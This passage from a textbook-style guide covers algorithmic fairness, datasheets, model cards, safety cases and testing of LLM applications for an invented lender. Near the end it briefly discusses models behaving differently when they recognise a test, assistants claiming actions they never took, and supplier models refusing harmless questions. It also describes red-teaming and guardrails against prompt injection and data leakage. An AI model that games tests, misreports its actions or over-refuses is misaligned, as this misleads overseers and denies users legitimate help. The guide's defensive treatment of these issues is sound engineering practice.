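VRS reduced the racial distance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 comparisons, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Differences by sex were already small without VRS. These results probably overstate the system's effectiveness, since the researchers had no access to Meta's eligible shares and estimated them by averaging the audiences that VRS produced. But the system clearly changed who saw the advertisements. Black users made up 60–65% of the audience for the hair product without it and 43–44% with it.

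VRS also reduced the number of people who saw each advertisement by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. With a fixed budget, these are nearly the same finding, because if $20 reaches a tenth fewer people, each one costs about a ninth more. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, the audience became more balanced, but fewer people in each group saw the advertisement. This is similar to closing the lender's gap by refusing more people in group A, although Meta may not have intended it.

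The two copies of each advertisement went to different people, so competition from other advertisers may explain part of the difference within any one pair. The campaigns were also tiny, so a landlord spending thousands of dollars might see a larger or smaller effect.

These tests also matter to the lender, because it advertises loans. Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend VRS to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement does not cover. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advertisement as employment or credit, 55–60% of its audience was Black, close to the result without VRS, and the distance stayed above 10%. They tried this with only one advertisement and three audiences, but a lender that assumes Meta is balancing the audience for its loan advertisements could well be wrong.

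The loss of reach may be avoidable. The researchers split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In the vast majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group measured than VRS did. A landlord couldn't do this, because Meta's rules for advertisers, *Special Ad Categories*, forbid targeting housing advertisements by sex or postcode. Meta could split the budget itself using its estimates of race, but it would then be openly allocating money by race and sex, which raises much the same legal question as the lender's separate cut-offs. VRS's indirect design avoids this, which is perhaps its main advantage.

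### The end of court oversight

According to the Justice Department, the court's oversight under the agreement lasted until June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced whether VRS kept running after that date. The department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest covering the summer of 2024. Each report covers four months, so several more should have followed. As of November 2025, the court's docket had no entry later than January 2023.

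Meta's limits on advertisers were still in force in May 2026. They include the ban on targeting by sex or postcode, a minimum radius of 15 miles for housing advertisements in the United States, and the removal of lookalike audiences. These rules govern what advertisers may request, so one can't tell from them whether Meta is still correcting the auction. Outsiders could find out by repeating the paired tests, and the 72 advertisements in the main experiment cost at most $1,440.

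### Meeting a target without reducing harm

VRS met the agreement's standard, which was based on the mix of impressions because Meta could count them. But the government was concerned about people missing out on housing. After being shown an advertisement, a family still has to notice it, apply, pass the landlord's checks and afford the rent. Neither Guidehouse nor the independent researchers counted how many people found a home, and Meta alone probably couldn't.

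The lender can do better because it sees more of what happens to its customers. In addition to its limit of two percentage points, it could require a new version to approve at least as many reliable applicants in each group as the old version did on the same test cases. This would stop the team from closing the gap by turning away good borrowers in group A, but it would not catch approvals of people in group B who then default. To catch those, the team would have to follow the extra borrowers for two years and count how many fall behind on their payments.

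## Documentation and safety cases

Much of what the lender's team knows about its data could disappear when one engineer leaves. She knows that the upload page turned some applicants away, and that collections staff may have recorded late payers in group B as defaulters too early. Next year's team could train a new model on the same table without knowing any of this. To prevent this, practitioners write datasheets for data and model cards for models. When a system could injure people, engineers may also write a safety case, a longer argument that the system is safe enough to use.

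### Datasheets and model cards

Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), when machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset. Whoever creates the data answers questions in seven areas. These are some invented entries for the lender's 1,500 applicants:

| Area | Entry | Decision it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | The lender ran the trial to win customers in two cities | Whether the data suit a national model |
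| Composition | 500 of the 1,500 applicants are in group B | Whether to collect more data before testing for a two-point gap |
| Collection | People who gave up on the upload page are missing | Whether to fix the page and sample again |
| Cleaning and labelling | Staff recorded group B's late payers as defaulters a week sooner | Whether to correct the labels before training |
| Uses | Nobody has checked the data for mortgages | Whether to refuse a request from the mortgage team |
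| Distribution | The file contains income records | Whether a contractor may have a copy |
| Maintenance | The risk team last updated the file in March | Whether the data are too old |

A datasheet is mainly for engineers deciding whether to use a dataset, but managers and auditors can also follow it because it is in ordinary language. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that one aim of a datasheet is to help the dataset's creator anticipate ethical problems while filling it in.

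Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards a year after datasheets. A model card lists what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it performs badly. The lender's card should include the personal loans the model covers, the cut-off, the test data, and the wrongful refusal rates of 20% and 30% with their uncertainty. The head of lending could delay the release because of those rates, and a loan officer could learn from the card not to use the score to set interest rates. An entry such as "the model may contain bias" would help neither of them, because it is true of almost any model.

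### How complete published model cards are

Developers share models on Hugging Face, a website that held nearly three million of them at the latest count. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They ran a program that turns each model's page into a machine-readable inventory and scores how much of the expected information it found.

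The average score on the items that belong in a model card was 19.5%. The program found a named dataset for 39% of the models, limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. Almost every model had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text.

The program probably missed a lot. It found no intended use or evaluation metric for any model, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of the 100 Hugging Face model cards it examined. The zeros therefore look like a failure to extract text, and the other percentages may also be too low. But the smaller study also found that cards covered technical topics such as architecture much better than safety topics, and more than 80% had nothing on interpretability.

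It is hard to tell whether model cards are improving. An earlier analysis of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that 14% disclosed their training data. The newer figure of 39% comes from a different method and excludes rarely downloaded models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for only 67% of the models on the site, with a median length of about 238 words.

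Erfan and colleagues found limitations listed for 49% of models whose pages gave both a research paper and a dataset, compared with 7% of those that gave neither. A lender choosing a model can therefore treat the presence of both as a rough sign of better documentation. If a model's card lists no limitations, the lender should assume that it will have to find them itself.

### An experiment with datasheets

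Even a complete datasheet helps only if engineers read it and notice what matters. Boyd tested this with 23 people who worked with or were studying machine learning (*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, 2020). The experiment was also published as a journal article in 2021.

Participants received a brief from a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted to recognise repeat thieves and spot "suspicious behavior" on its security cameras. They also got 171 photographs of faces to consider as training data. About 89% of the pictures appeared to show white people and 71% showed men. Boyd gave a datasheet to 11 randomly chosen participants, then asked everyone to think aloud for about 25 minutes while planning what to do. Nobody mentioned ethics to them until the end of the interview that followed.

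Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem during the task, compared with four of the 12 without one. Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet without encouragement. The one who didn't open it never mentioned an ethical problem, even when asked directly.

These results are encouraging, but the sample is too small to settle the question. If datasheets made no difference, chance would give the datasheet group a lead at least this large about 15% of the time. Boyd's datasheet also stated that the pictures were mostly of white men and that the people in them might not have agreed to this use. A team that wants others to adopt its data might be less frank. Only four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they raised their first problem. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so race and policing were already on many people's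 minds.

Participants who noticed a problem did not necessarily know how to fix it. Eight suggested collecting more pictures, but two considered darkening the photographs of light-skinned people. One of them then realised that facial features also differ. Four considered replacing the dataset, which was probably the best idea, and all four had a datasheet.

By the end of the interview, all 12 participants without a datasheet had named at least one ethical problem, although five did so only when asked directly. A manager could easily ask that question in a meeting. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals, because people who hear the same question every week may start to answer "no" out of habit.

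### A safety case for a sepsis alert

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An engineer can fill in a datasheet and a model card without making this argument. To build a safety case, engineers divide the top claim into sub-claims and support each with its own evidence. A good case also lists the assumptions that would defeat a sub-claim if they were false.

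Consider an invented hospital that wants software to warn nurses about sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. The software reads each patient's temperature, pulse and blood tests. The top claim is that, on the adult general wards, patients will be less likely to get late treatment for sepsis with the alert than with nurses' checks alone. The case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
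|---|---|---|
| The alert flags at least 80% of cases three hours before treatment would otherwise start | It flagged 344 of 400 past cases in time | Doctors already suspected sepsis and had ordered blood tests, and the alert reacts to those tests |
| Nurses respond to alerts | In an eight-week trial, they examined 92% of flagged patients within 30 minutes | False alarms increase in the flu season and nurses start to ignore them |
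| Nurses still catch the cases that the alert misses | They kept up their four-hourly checks during the trial | After some months, they skip patients who have no alert |
| Staff notice when the alert stops working | Engineers cut the data feed and a warning appeared within a minute | The feed slows down instead of stopping, and the software uses old readings |

The 86% in the first row (344 of 400 cases) is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to 89%, but it could overstate how often the alert told doctors something new. If they had already suspected sepsis in 100 of those 344 cases, the figure would be only 244 of 400, or 61%. A larger test of the same kind would not reveal this. Someone has to look up when and why the doctors ordered the blood tests.

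The second row depends on how often nurses see a false alarm. If 2% of 10,000 patients develop sepsis and the alert flags 86% of them and 5% of everyone else, it produces 172 correct alerts and 490 false ones, so about one in four alerts is correct. If the false alarm rate doubles in winter, only about one in seven is correct, and nurses may respond more slowly than they did in the trial.

The argument as a whole is also weaker than any one row suggests. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each of the four sub-claims, and their doubts are independent, they should be only about 66% sure that all four are true (0.9⁴). The case leaves out patients who get antibiotics they don't need, so the hospital would need a separate claim about them.

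### AMLAS stage by stage

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), describes the University of York's method for collecting this kind of evidence while building a model. The method has six stages. At the end of each, the team fills in a ready-made argument pattern, and together these arguments make up the safety case for the machine-learning component.

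In the first stage, the team decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the model has to meet. The sepsis alert can be allowed to miss more cases if nurses continue their checks than if it replaces those checks. The team must also describe the setting where the model will be used. For example, models that predict deaths among Covid-19 patients in intensive care are very sensitive to each hospital's admission rules, which change with the demand for beds.

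AMLAS assumes that the system's requirements are right, because hazard analysis should already have established them. If the hospital had asked only for early warning of the cases doctors diagnose, a team could complete all six stages with an alert that does not flag the patients doctors miss.

In the second stage, the team makes the requirements measurable. In one of the guidance's examples, "identify pedestrians" becomes a rule that the box the software draws around a person may be at most 10% too large in any dimension. The requirements must cover both performance and robustness, meaning the model still works when inputs differ somewhat from the training data. For the sepsis alert, the 80% target is a performance requirement, and a robustness requirement might cover patients with a missing blood test. Experts then review whether a model that met these requirements would be safe in practice,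 or the team checks this in a simulation.

The third stage covers data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. No team can collect fully complete data. Just 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations. The team has to find the gaps and explain why they are acceptable. Data can also be unbalanced. In the data for DeepMind's model of acute kidney failure, 93.6% of the patients were male. The labels must be accurate too. In one study of eye disease, errors fell by 30% when three specialists labeled the data by resolving their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.

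In the fourth stage, developers train the model, compare candidate versions on test data they did not train on, and log their choices and reasons. They also have to weigh errors by severity. In another eye-disease system, for example, sending an urgent patient home for observation is much worse than misjudging a semi-urgent one.

In the fifth stage, people sufficiently independent of the developers verify the model. They check every safety requirement at least once, by testing or by mathematical proof. The people who gather the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail. The developers mustn't see this data, because they could then fix those particular failures and leave similar ones in place.

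The last stage is deployment. Engineers connect the model to the rest of the system, plan for wrong outputs and monitor whether their assumptions still hold. The hospital could first run the alert silently for a few months and compare it with what doctors do. The guidance also gives the example of a car that hands control to the driver when it becomes too dark for its pedestrian detector. That handover doesn't protect anyone if the driver is looking at a phone, as in the Uber crash. The team has to repeat this stage whenever it updates the model.

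AMLAS takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians and reports that the process produces 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy also lists published cases on wildfire detection and sepsis treatment, and reports that companies around the world use AMLAS. Published cases are good evidence that a team can complete the process, but they don't establish that it makes patients or pedestrians safer.

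The guidance mainly concerns models that learn once from labelled examples, such as the sepsis alert. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error. Other researchers have begun to sketch safety cases for language models, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews several of them.

### Technical standards

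UL publishes a standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles, UL 4600. The third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still current in June 2026. It covers how to build and evaluate the safety argument and lists topics to consider. The argument has to cover the software, maintenance and any outside services the vehicle relies on. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects teams to add to the lists.

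The standard does not cover how well a human supervises the driving. A company that relies on human supervision, as Uber did with its test car, would need a separate argument that its operators stay alert.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in ordinary production vehicles, including those with a human driver. It describes properties of an AI system that a manufacturer can use to support a claim that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO has listed it as "to be revised" (stage 90.92) since February 2026, so a team that uses it should expect changes.

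Neither document is meant for lenders or hospitals, but these organisations could use ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assessing risks, assigning responsibilities and keeping records. An auditor can examine a datasheet or a safety case as part of the evidence. But a certificate applies to the management system, so the lender could earn one while its model still had a ten-point gap in wrongful refusals.

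### Do authors look for flaws?

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them want to reach a particular conclusion. Their company has usually already spent a lot of money on the system. They are likely to search for evidence that supports the claim, stop when they have enough, and treat contrary results as exceptions. If they write the case only to satisfy a regulator, they have even less reason to look for problems.

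The safety case method can encourage teams to justify gaps instead of fixing them. Hawkins and colleagues use a common definition of a safety case that calls for a "compelling" argument, and their argument patterns come with the top claim already written. In the data stage, that claim is that the data are sufficient. When a team finds that its data fall short of a requirement, it has to justify the discrepancy. It may honestly conclude that it can't and collect more data, but if the team is tired, it can nearly always think of a justification.

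Independent review is one safeguard. In AMLAS, hidden test data and separate verifiers make it harder for developers to choose flattering results. Under the guidance, verifiers should be more independent when failure would do more damage, and in the most serious cases they should come from a different organisation. However, reviewers who see only the finished argument may check that each claim has evidence without asking which claims are missing. The hospital could pay an outside doctor to write the strongest case against the alert before seeing the developers' case for it.

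A second reply is to record doubts as carefully as support. Each entry in the last column of the sepsis table should have an owner, a date and a test that could settle it. The doubt about blood tests, for instance, might go to a doctor who reads 50 patient files by the end of the month. If the doubt is still open on release day, whoever approves the release has to accept it by name. Recording doubts will not remove them all. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse the causes of uncertainty in safety arguments for AI and propose several additions to conventional methods. They expect the additions together to close only part of the gap with conventional safety-critical systems.

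The team can also revise the case after incidents. If a patient dies of sepsis without an alert, the hospital should find out which sub-claim was false or missing. Near misses are useful too, because they are more common and do less harm. Reviewers should be suspicious of a case that hasn't changed after a year of use, since few teams get all their assumptions right the first time.

These replies seem sensible, and the first two take little work compared with building the system. But all of them depend on someone having the authority to delay a release when the argument fails.

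### What engineers can prove

Engineers can prove some claims mathematically instead of relying on samples and judgement. A proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, not just the cases someone tested. Hawkins and colleagues describe a neural network that gives drones steering advice to prevent collisions. Engineers used automated proof tools to check that its alerts were consistent.

Engineers can also prove that ordinary code meets a requirement, as long as they can state the requirement exactly. For example, they might prove that a program never reads past the end of a list. Because that requirement is exact, a computer can check every step of the proof.

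The lender could use the same approach for the code around its chat assistant. "The program never withdraws an application unless the applicant has pressed the confirm button for that application" is precise enough to prove. The proof would hold whatever the language model wrote, provided the assistant has no other way to withdraw an application, but it would not show that the applicant understood what the button does.

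Proofs about a learned model are often less useful than they sound. Engineers can prove that a network will classify one photograph the same way if no pixel changes by more than 0.06, but as Hawkins and colleagues point out, this is little evidence of whether the network works in the rain. To prove that it does, an engineer would first have to define "works in the rain" mathematically, and nobody can prove that the definition is right.

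"Fair" and "harmless" are harder still to translate. The lender could define fairness as equal opportunity, and a program could calculate the gap exactly for the 1,500 applicants in the table. But the requirement is about future applicants, and no proof can establish who will apply next year or which of them would repay. For the chat assistant, a definition of "harmless" would have to cover every reply that might lead somebody into debt, and whether a reply does that depends on who reads it.

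A team can also prove a precise property that isn't the one it needs. Like a matched-pair test, a proof that changing the entry for sex never changes the model's decision would not rule out bias, because occupation could still act as a stand-in for sex.

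## Testing applications built on large language models

Nobody can prove that the lender's chat assistant is harmless, so the team has to test it. The fairness test for the repayment model doesn't help much, because it compares each decision with a record of who repaid, and there is no comparable record of correct replies.

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs on the same case. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the randomness to zero removed the disagreement in three of the four models run locally, but a model on a supplier's servers still gave inconsistent decisions.

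The supplier can also replace the model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select its test questions. Before the final tests, Google had retired that model and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A lender that had built on the old model would have been running a different one without changing its own code.

### Building an evaluation suite

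Teams can address these problems by building an evaluation suite, a stored set of test inputs with scoring rules that they rerun whenever the model, prompt or code changes.

Failures are a good place to start when writing tests. Before release, colleagues can find some by trying the assistant. Twelve of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed began with these informal "vibe checks", and one called them irreplaceable. After release, complaints and transcripts reveal more failures. Pan and colleagues saw teams in several industries start with a small set of questions and agreed answers, then add real conversations that experts had reviewed. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) similarly proposes expanding the test set as the prompt develops.

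Suppose the assistant falsely told an applicant that a missed payment would not affect her credit record. An engineer removes her personal details and stores her message, the conversation before it and the documents the system retrieved. The engineer then writes down that any acceptable reply must explain that the lender reports missed payments and must not promise her an exception. A few variants are also worth adding, such as the same question with spelling mistakes, in Spanish, or after ten messages about something else.

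A test case should also help the team find the cause of a failure. If the system retrieved the right page but the assistant still answered wrongly, the fault is probably in the prompt or the model, so checking retrieval separately can save days. One of van der Maden's interviewees used STPA to write requirements and tied every test to one of them, so when a test failed, the team knew which requirement the product had broken.

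Next the team chooses a scorer. An exact rule is a few lines of code, such as a check that the reply contains "$35". It costs almost nothing and always gives the same result, but it fails a reply that contains "thirty-five dollars". A person can judge tone and notice what a reply leaves out, but may get through only 30 conversations an hour. Another language model, known as a judge, can score thousands of replies against written instructions, but it makes mistakes. Of the 31 practitioners who told Pan and colleagues how they checked outputs, 74% relied on people, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used rules. *AlphaEval* (2026) reports a survey of 27 companies in which 70.4% left testing to developers as a side task and only 18.5% had dedicated testers.

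The team must also set pass marks. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, gives those for an in-house marketing assistant. Its requirements included that a new version succeed on 80% of all cases, pass 95% of the safety cases and cite a source in 80% of the answers that needed one. Engineers reviewed any version that narrowly missed a mark, and the gate rejected any that scored below 70% of a mark. Over 38 runs, the gate rejected two versions, both of which would have passed without the citation check.

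The lender should not copy the 95% mark for safety, because it could then release a version that gave ruinous advice in five out of 100 safety cases. The assistant should have to pass every case that involves severe harm on every run, while 90% may be good enough for tone. The team should also agree on what to do if a version fails. One of van der Maden's interviewees asked colleagues whether they would withdraw a product that got bad scores, and nobody answered.

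Maiorano's suite grew from 59 cases to 133, and the success rate fell as harder cases went in. A lower score can therefore mean that the suite has improved, so a team should compare old and new versions of the assistant on the same cases. It should also rerun the suite every week or so, even if the team has changed nothing, in case the supplier has changed the model. But a suite covers only the faults someone thought to test for, and in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that had done well in its tests.

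### How much a clean run proves

Suppose the assistant fails on a share *p* of requests. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after a run with no failures,

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / *n*

An application that passes all 300 of its tests could still have a failure rate as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million requests. If it fails one of the 300, the rate could be as high as about 1.6%.

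The formula also holds only if the tests resemble real requests. If all 300 are rewordings of one question about fees, the team learns very little about how the assistant handles missed payments.

### Succeeding every time

If an assistant does a task correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will succeed five times in a row only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The same average score could also come from an assistant that always fails for the same 5% of applicants and always succeeds for the rest. If those 5% all have foreign payslips, the lender has a bias problem, and probably one it can fix. Engineers can tell the two situations apart only by running each case several times.

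Kelly and colleagues did this with 18 models. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and arranged them in families of four close variants. Each model answered each question six times. If *c* of *n* answers are right, the chance that *k* answers drawn from them are all right is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *c*. A model with five right answers out of six scores 83% on a single try. Its chance of getting four out of four is 5/15, or 33%.

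The strictest measure multiplies this chance across the four variants, so a model needs 16 right answers. The five best models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strictest measure.

GPT-6.2 Astra had a single-try score of 97.8% and a strict score of 92.4%. If its errors had been independent, its strict score would have been about 70% (0.978¹⁶), but they fell mostly on the same few questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right.

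The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, so these models probably fail less often on ordinary requests. Misread pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The lender's assistant must read photographs of payslips, so the team should score those cases separately from typed questions.

Models did much worse on *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out banking tasks. Four models each attempted 25 tasks eight times. In its best setting, the most consistent model had a 44% chance of completing a task in both of two attempts, and it completed 32% of the tasks all eight times.

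### Using a model to score replies

A judge can err in both directions. Its sensitivity is the share of bad replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good replies that it leaves alone. Suppose the lender's judge flags 5% of replies and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that statisticians have long used for imperfect tests:

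true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the lender, this gives 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. In 10,000 replies, about 230 would be bad. The judge would catch 207 of them and also flag 293 of the 9,770 good replies. More than half of its flags would therefore be false alarms, even though it classifies 97% of good replies correctly.

To find the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample of replies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, used GPT-5.4 to decide whether comments from two reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The study then used these rates to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs.

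When bad replies are rare, a small error in the judge's specificity has a large effect on the corrected rate of bad replies. If the lender has people label 200 good replies and the judge flags six of them, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.94 to 0.99. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak judges, because it divides by a number close to zero. The team should also label a fresh sample when the assistant changes, since a new version may write more persuasive wrong answers that the judge misses.

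The correction does not help if the judge's findings never reach the release gate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their company's food-ordering agent in *Catching One in Five*. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the gate failed none, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 defects.

The judge had flagged many of the problems, writing a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described trouble with confirming an order or with the contents of the basket. But the scoring form had only three categories, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The scores didn't affect the gate anyway, because the company had set it to fail only when the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. An engineer could have discovered this in an afternoon by running the gate on a conversation known to be bad.

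Many of the defects also spanned several messages. In one test, a customer asked what was in her basket, mentioned that she was allergic to dairy, and told the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge needs the whole conversation and the actual order, not just the last reply, to check whether the basket contains dairy. If a team also uses models to write the tasks and simulate the customer, those models add more sources of error, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns can compound.

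### Testing generated text for bias

Engineers can also run matched-pair tests on the assistant, using prompts instead of loan applications. *LangFair* (2025) describes a software package that builds the pairs from a team's own prompts.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people in London, made a copy of each with the sex swapped, and had several models summarise both versions. The summaries from Google's Gemma played down women's needs. In one pair, the man was described as a 78-year-old with a "complex medical history" and the woman as a lady living alone in a town house. A social worker who read only the summaries might well help the man first. Summaries from Meta's Llama 3, released the same year as Gemma, showed no significant differences between the sexes.

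Rickman also checked the automatic scorers and dropped one that rated how positive a text was, because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the original records. The lender should run the same check on its judge before using it to compare groups.

Older models often failed tests of this kind. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 15 of 16 studies (93.7%) found gender bias. Some recent audits have found much less. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models on patients who differed only in race and sex. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after they adjusted for the number of comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also found no difference in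 any of 36 planned comparisons covering hiring, lending and medical triage.

These results don't show that any particular product is unbiased. Young and Matthews's smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. Depending on the model and settings, the same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses. The lender therefore has to test the exact model and settings it uses.

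Chance differences between replies can hide a real gap. Suppose that, for any given request, the assistant offers a payment holiday to 50% of applicants in one group and 40% in another. If an engineer sends 1,000 matched pairs, the two replies will disagree in about 500. But if the engineer sent identical prompts instead, the replies would still disagree in about 490 pairs, averaged over the two groups. Bellibatlu and colleagues give the reason. For a yes-or-no action,

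expected disagreement = average disagreement between identical prompts + gap²

which here is 0.49 + 0.10² = 0.50. A ten-point gap adds only one point to the disagreement. The engineer should instead count which way the pairs disagree. In about 300 pairs only the first group gets the offer, and in about 200 only the second does, a difference far too large to put down to chance.

Test results also depend on how a prompt signals a person's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary and legal advice, and signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. The average gap between Black and White users was usually close to zero when names signalled race, but often not when dialect or a label did. In some cases, the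 direction of the gap depended on the signal. Few of the lender's applicants will state their race, but many will write in a dialect, so a test that changes only names could miss the gap that affects them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, which would make its score a poor guide to how it will treat customers. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what the requests had been for. When a request contained four identical applications under names associated with different races, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the applications also differed in quality, as real ones do, the models described it that way 2% of the time.

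The wording of the question made a big difference. Given multiple-choice answers, models picked "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised requests, but also for 74% of similar requests that contained no racial comparison. The study couldn't establish that recognising a test changed a model's decisions. Models ranked otherwise identical applications as ties whether the detail that varied was race or a hobby.

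Even so, the lender should make its test cases look like real conversations, with typing errors and irrelevant details. It can also score a sample of live conversations the same way it scores the suite. If the assistant does much better on the suite, something is wrong with the suite, whether or not the model has recognised it as a test.

### Red teaming

In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail. The lender's testers might try to get the assistant to reveal another applicant's details, promise a loan that nobody has approved, or follow instructions in an uploaded document. Security engineers are good at this, but a debt adviser will think of questions they won't, such as those a desperate person might ask.

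If the testers find 12 failures in a day, the team can't work out how often ordinary applicants will encounter one, because the testers were trying to cause failures. A day without failures is also weak evidence that the application is safe, particularly if everyone tried the same tricks. The main benefit of this testing is a list of weaknesses to fix and add to the test suite. Each weakness needs several test cases, since an engineer may fix the problem only for the exact wording that a tester used.

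### Guardrails

This testing will not catch every problem, so teams also need guardrails to block bad requests and replies. Suppose the assistant receives a million messages a month, and 1,000 of them are attempts to misuse it. A guardrail that stops 95% of these attempts and wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary messages will miss 50 attempts and block 9,990 ordinary messages. A looser setting might block only 2,000 ordinary messages but miss 200 attempts. The looser setting is probably better if the assistant can only look up fees, but 200 misses could be very expensive if it can change the bank account that receives a loan.

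Adding a second guardrail may help less if it uses a model similar to the first one's, because the two will tend to miss the same messages. If their errors were independent, two guardrails that each miss 5% of attempts would together miss only 0.25%.

False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. An applicant who writes that she is "drowning in debt" might set off a filter meant to detect suicide risk, and an applicant who writes in dialect might set off one meant to detect threats. The team should run ordinary messages from different groups through each guardrail and compare the rates of wrongful blocking, as it does with wrongful loan refusals.

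Model suppliers also have filters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of Kelly and colleagues' harmless questions and Claude Fable 5.2 refused 0.6%, while the Google and OpenAI models refused none. The lender may be unable to adjust a supplier's filter, so its test suite should count these refusals, and the assistant should offer the applicant a phone call when one occurs.

### Limiting what an agent can do

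Guardrail failures matter less when the assistant can do little. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed limited their agents in several ways. One agent could write bug reports but not change the live system, and a layer of ordinary code hid that system's details from it. Another had only the access rights of the person using it. Sixteen of the 20 teams also had their agents follow a predefined workflow. Because the teams put output quality first, these limits also served as security measures. They may not be enough for an agent that handles private data, as 69% of the agents in the survey did.

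The lender's server should let the assistant open only the logged-in applicant's file. An instruction in the prompt not to open other files is much weaker, because the model may not follow it or a cleverly worded message may override it.

The lender should require the confirm button for every action that is hard to undo, not just withdrawals. Ordinary code should write the confirmation request from the lender's records, for example "Withdraw application 4471 for $8,000?", because the model might describe the action wrongly. If anything changes before the applicant presses the button, the code should ask again. Tests should check both that the application doesn't act without confirmation and that it does act once the applicant confirms. Zhang and colleagues' agent sometimes placed orders without clear confirmation, and after the company fixed this, it sometimes failed to place orders that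 customers had plainly confirmed.

People who see ten confirmations a day stop reading them, so the lender could let the assistant save a draft without asking and require confirmation only for steps with serious consequences.

When engineers test these actions, they should check the lender's records as well as the assistant's reply. An assistant can write "I've withdrawn your application" when it has done nothing, or withdraw an application when the applicant only asked how withdrawal works. The reply could read well in both cases.

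## Release, monitoring and response to failures

After a new version passes its tests, the lender can release it in stages to limit the damage if the tests missed something. Suppose an engineer changes the lender's software to calculate income from the last twelve months instead of the last three, so that seasonal workers look less risky. The new code adds up the income on file and divides by twelve. An applicant who arrived in the country eight months ago has only eight months of records, so the code understates her monthly income by a third.

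### Code review

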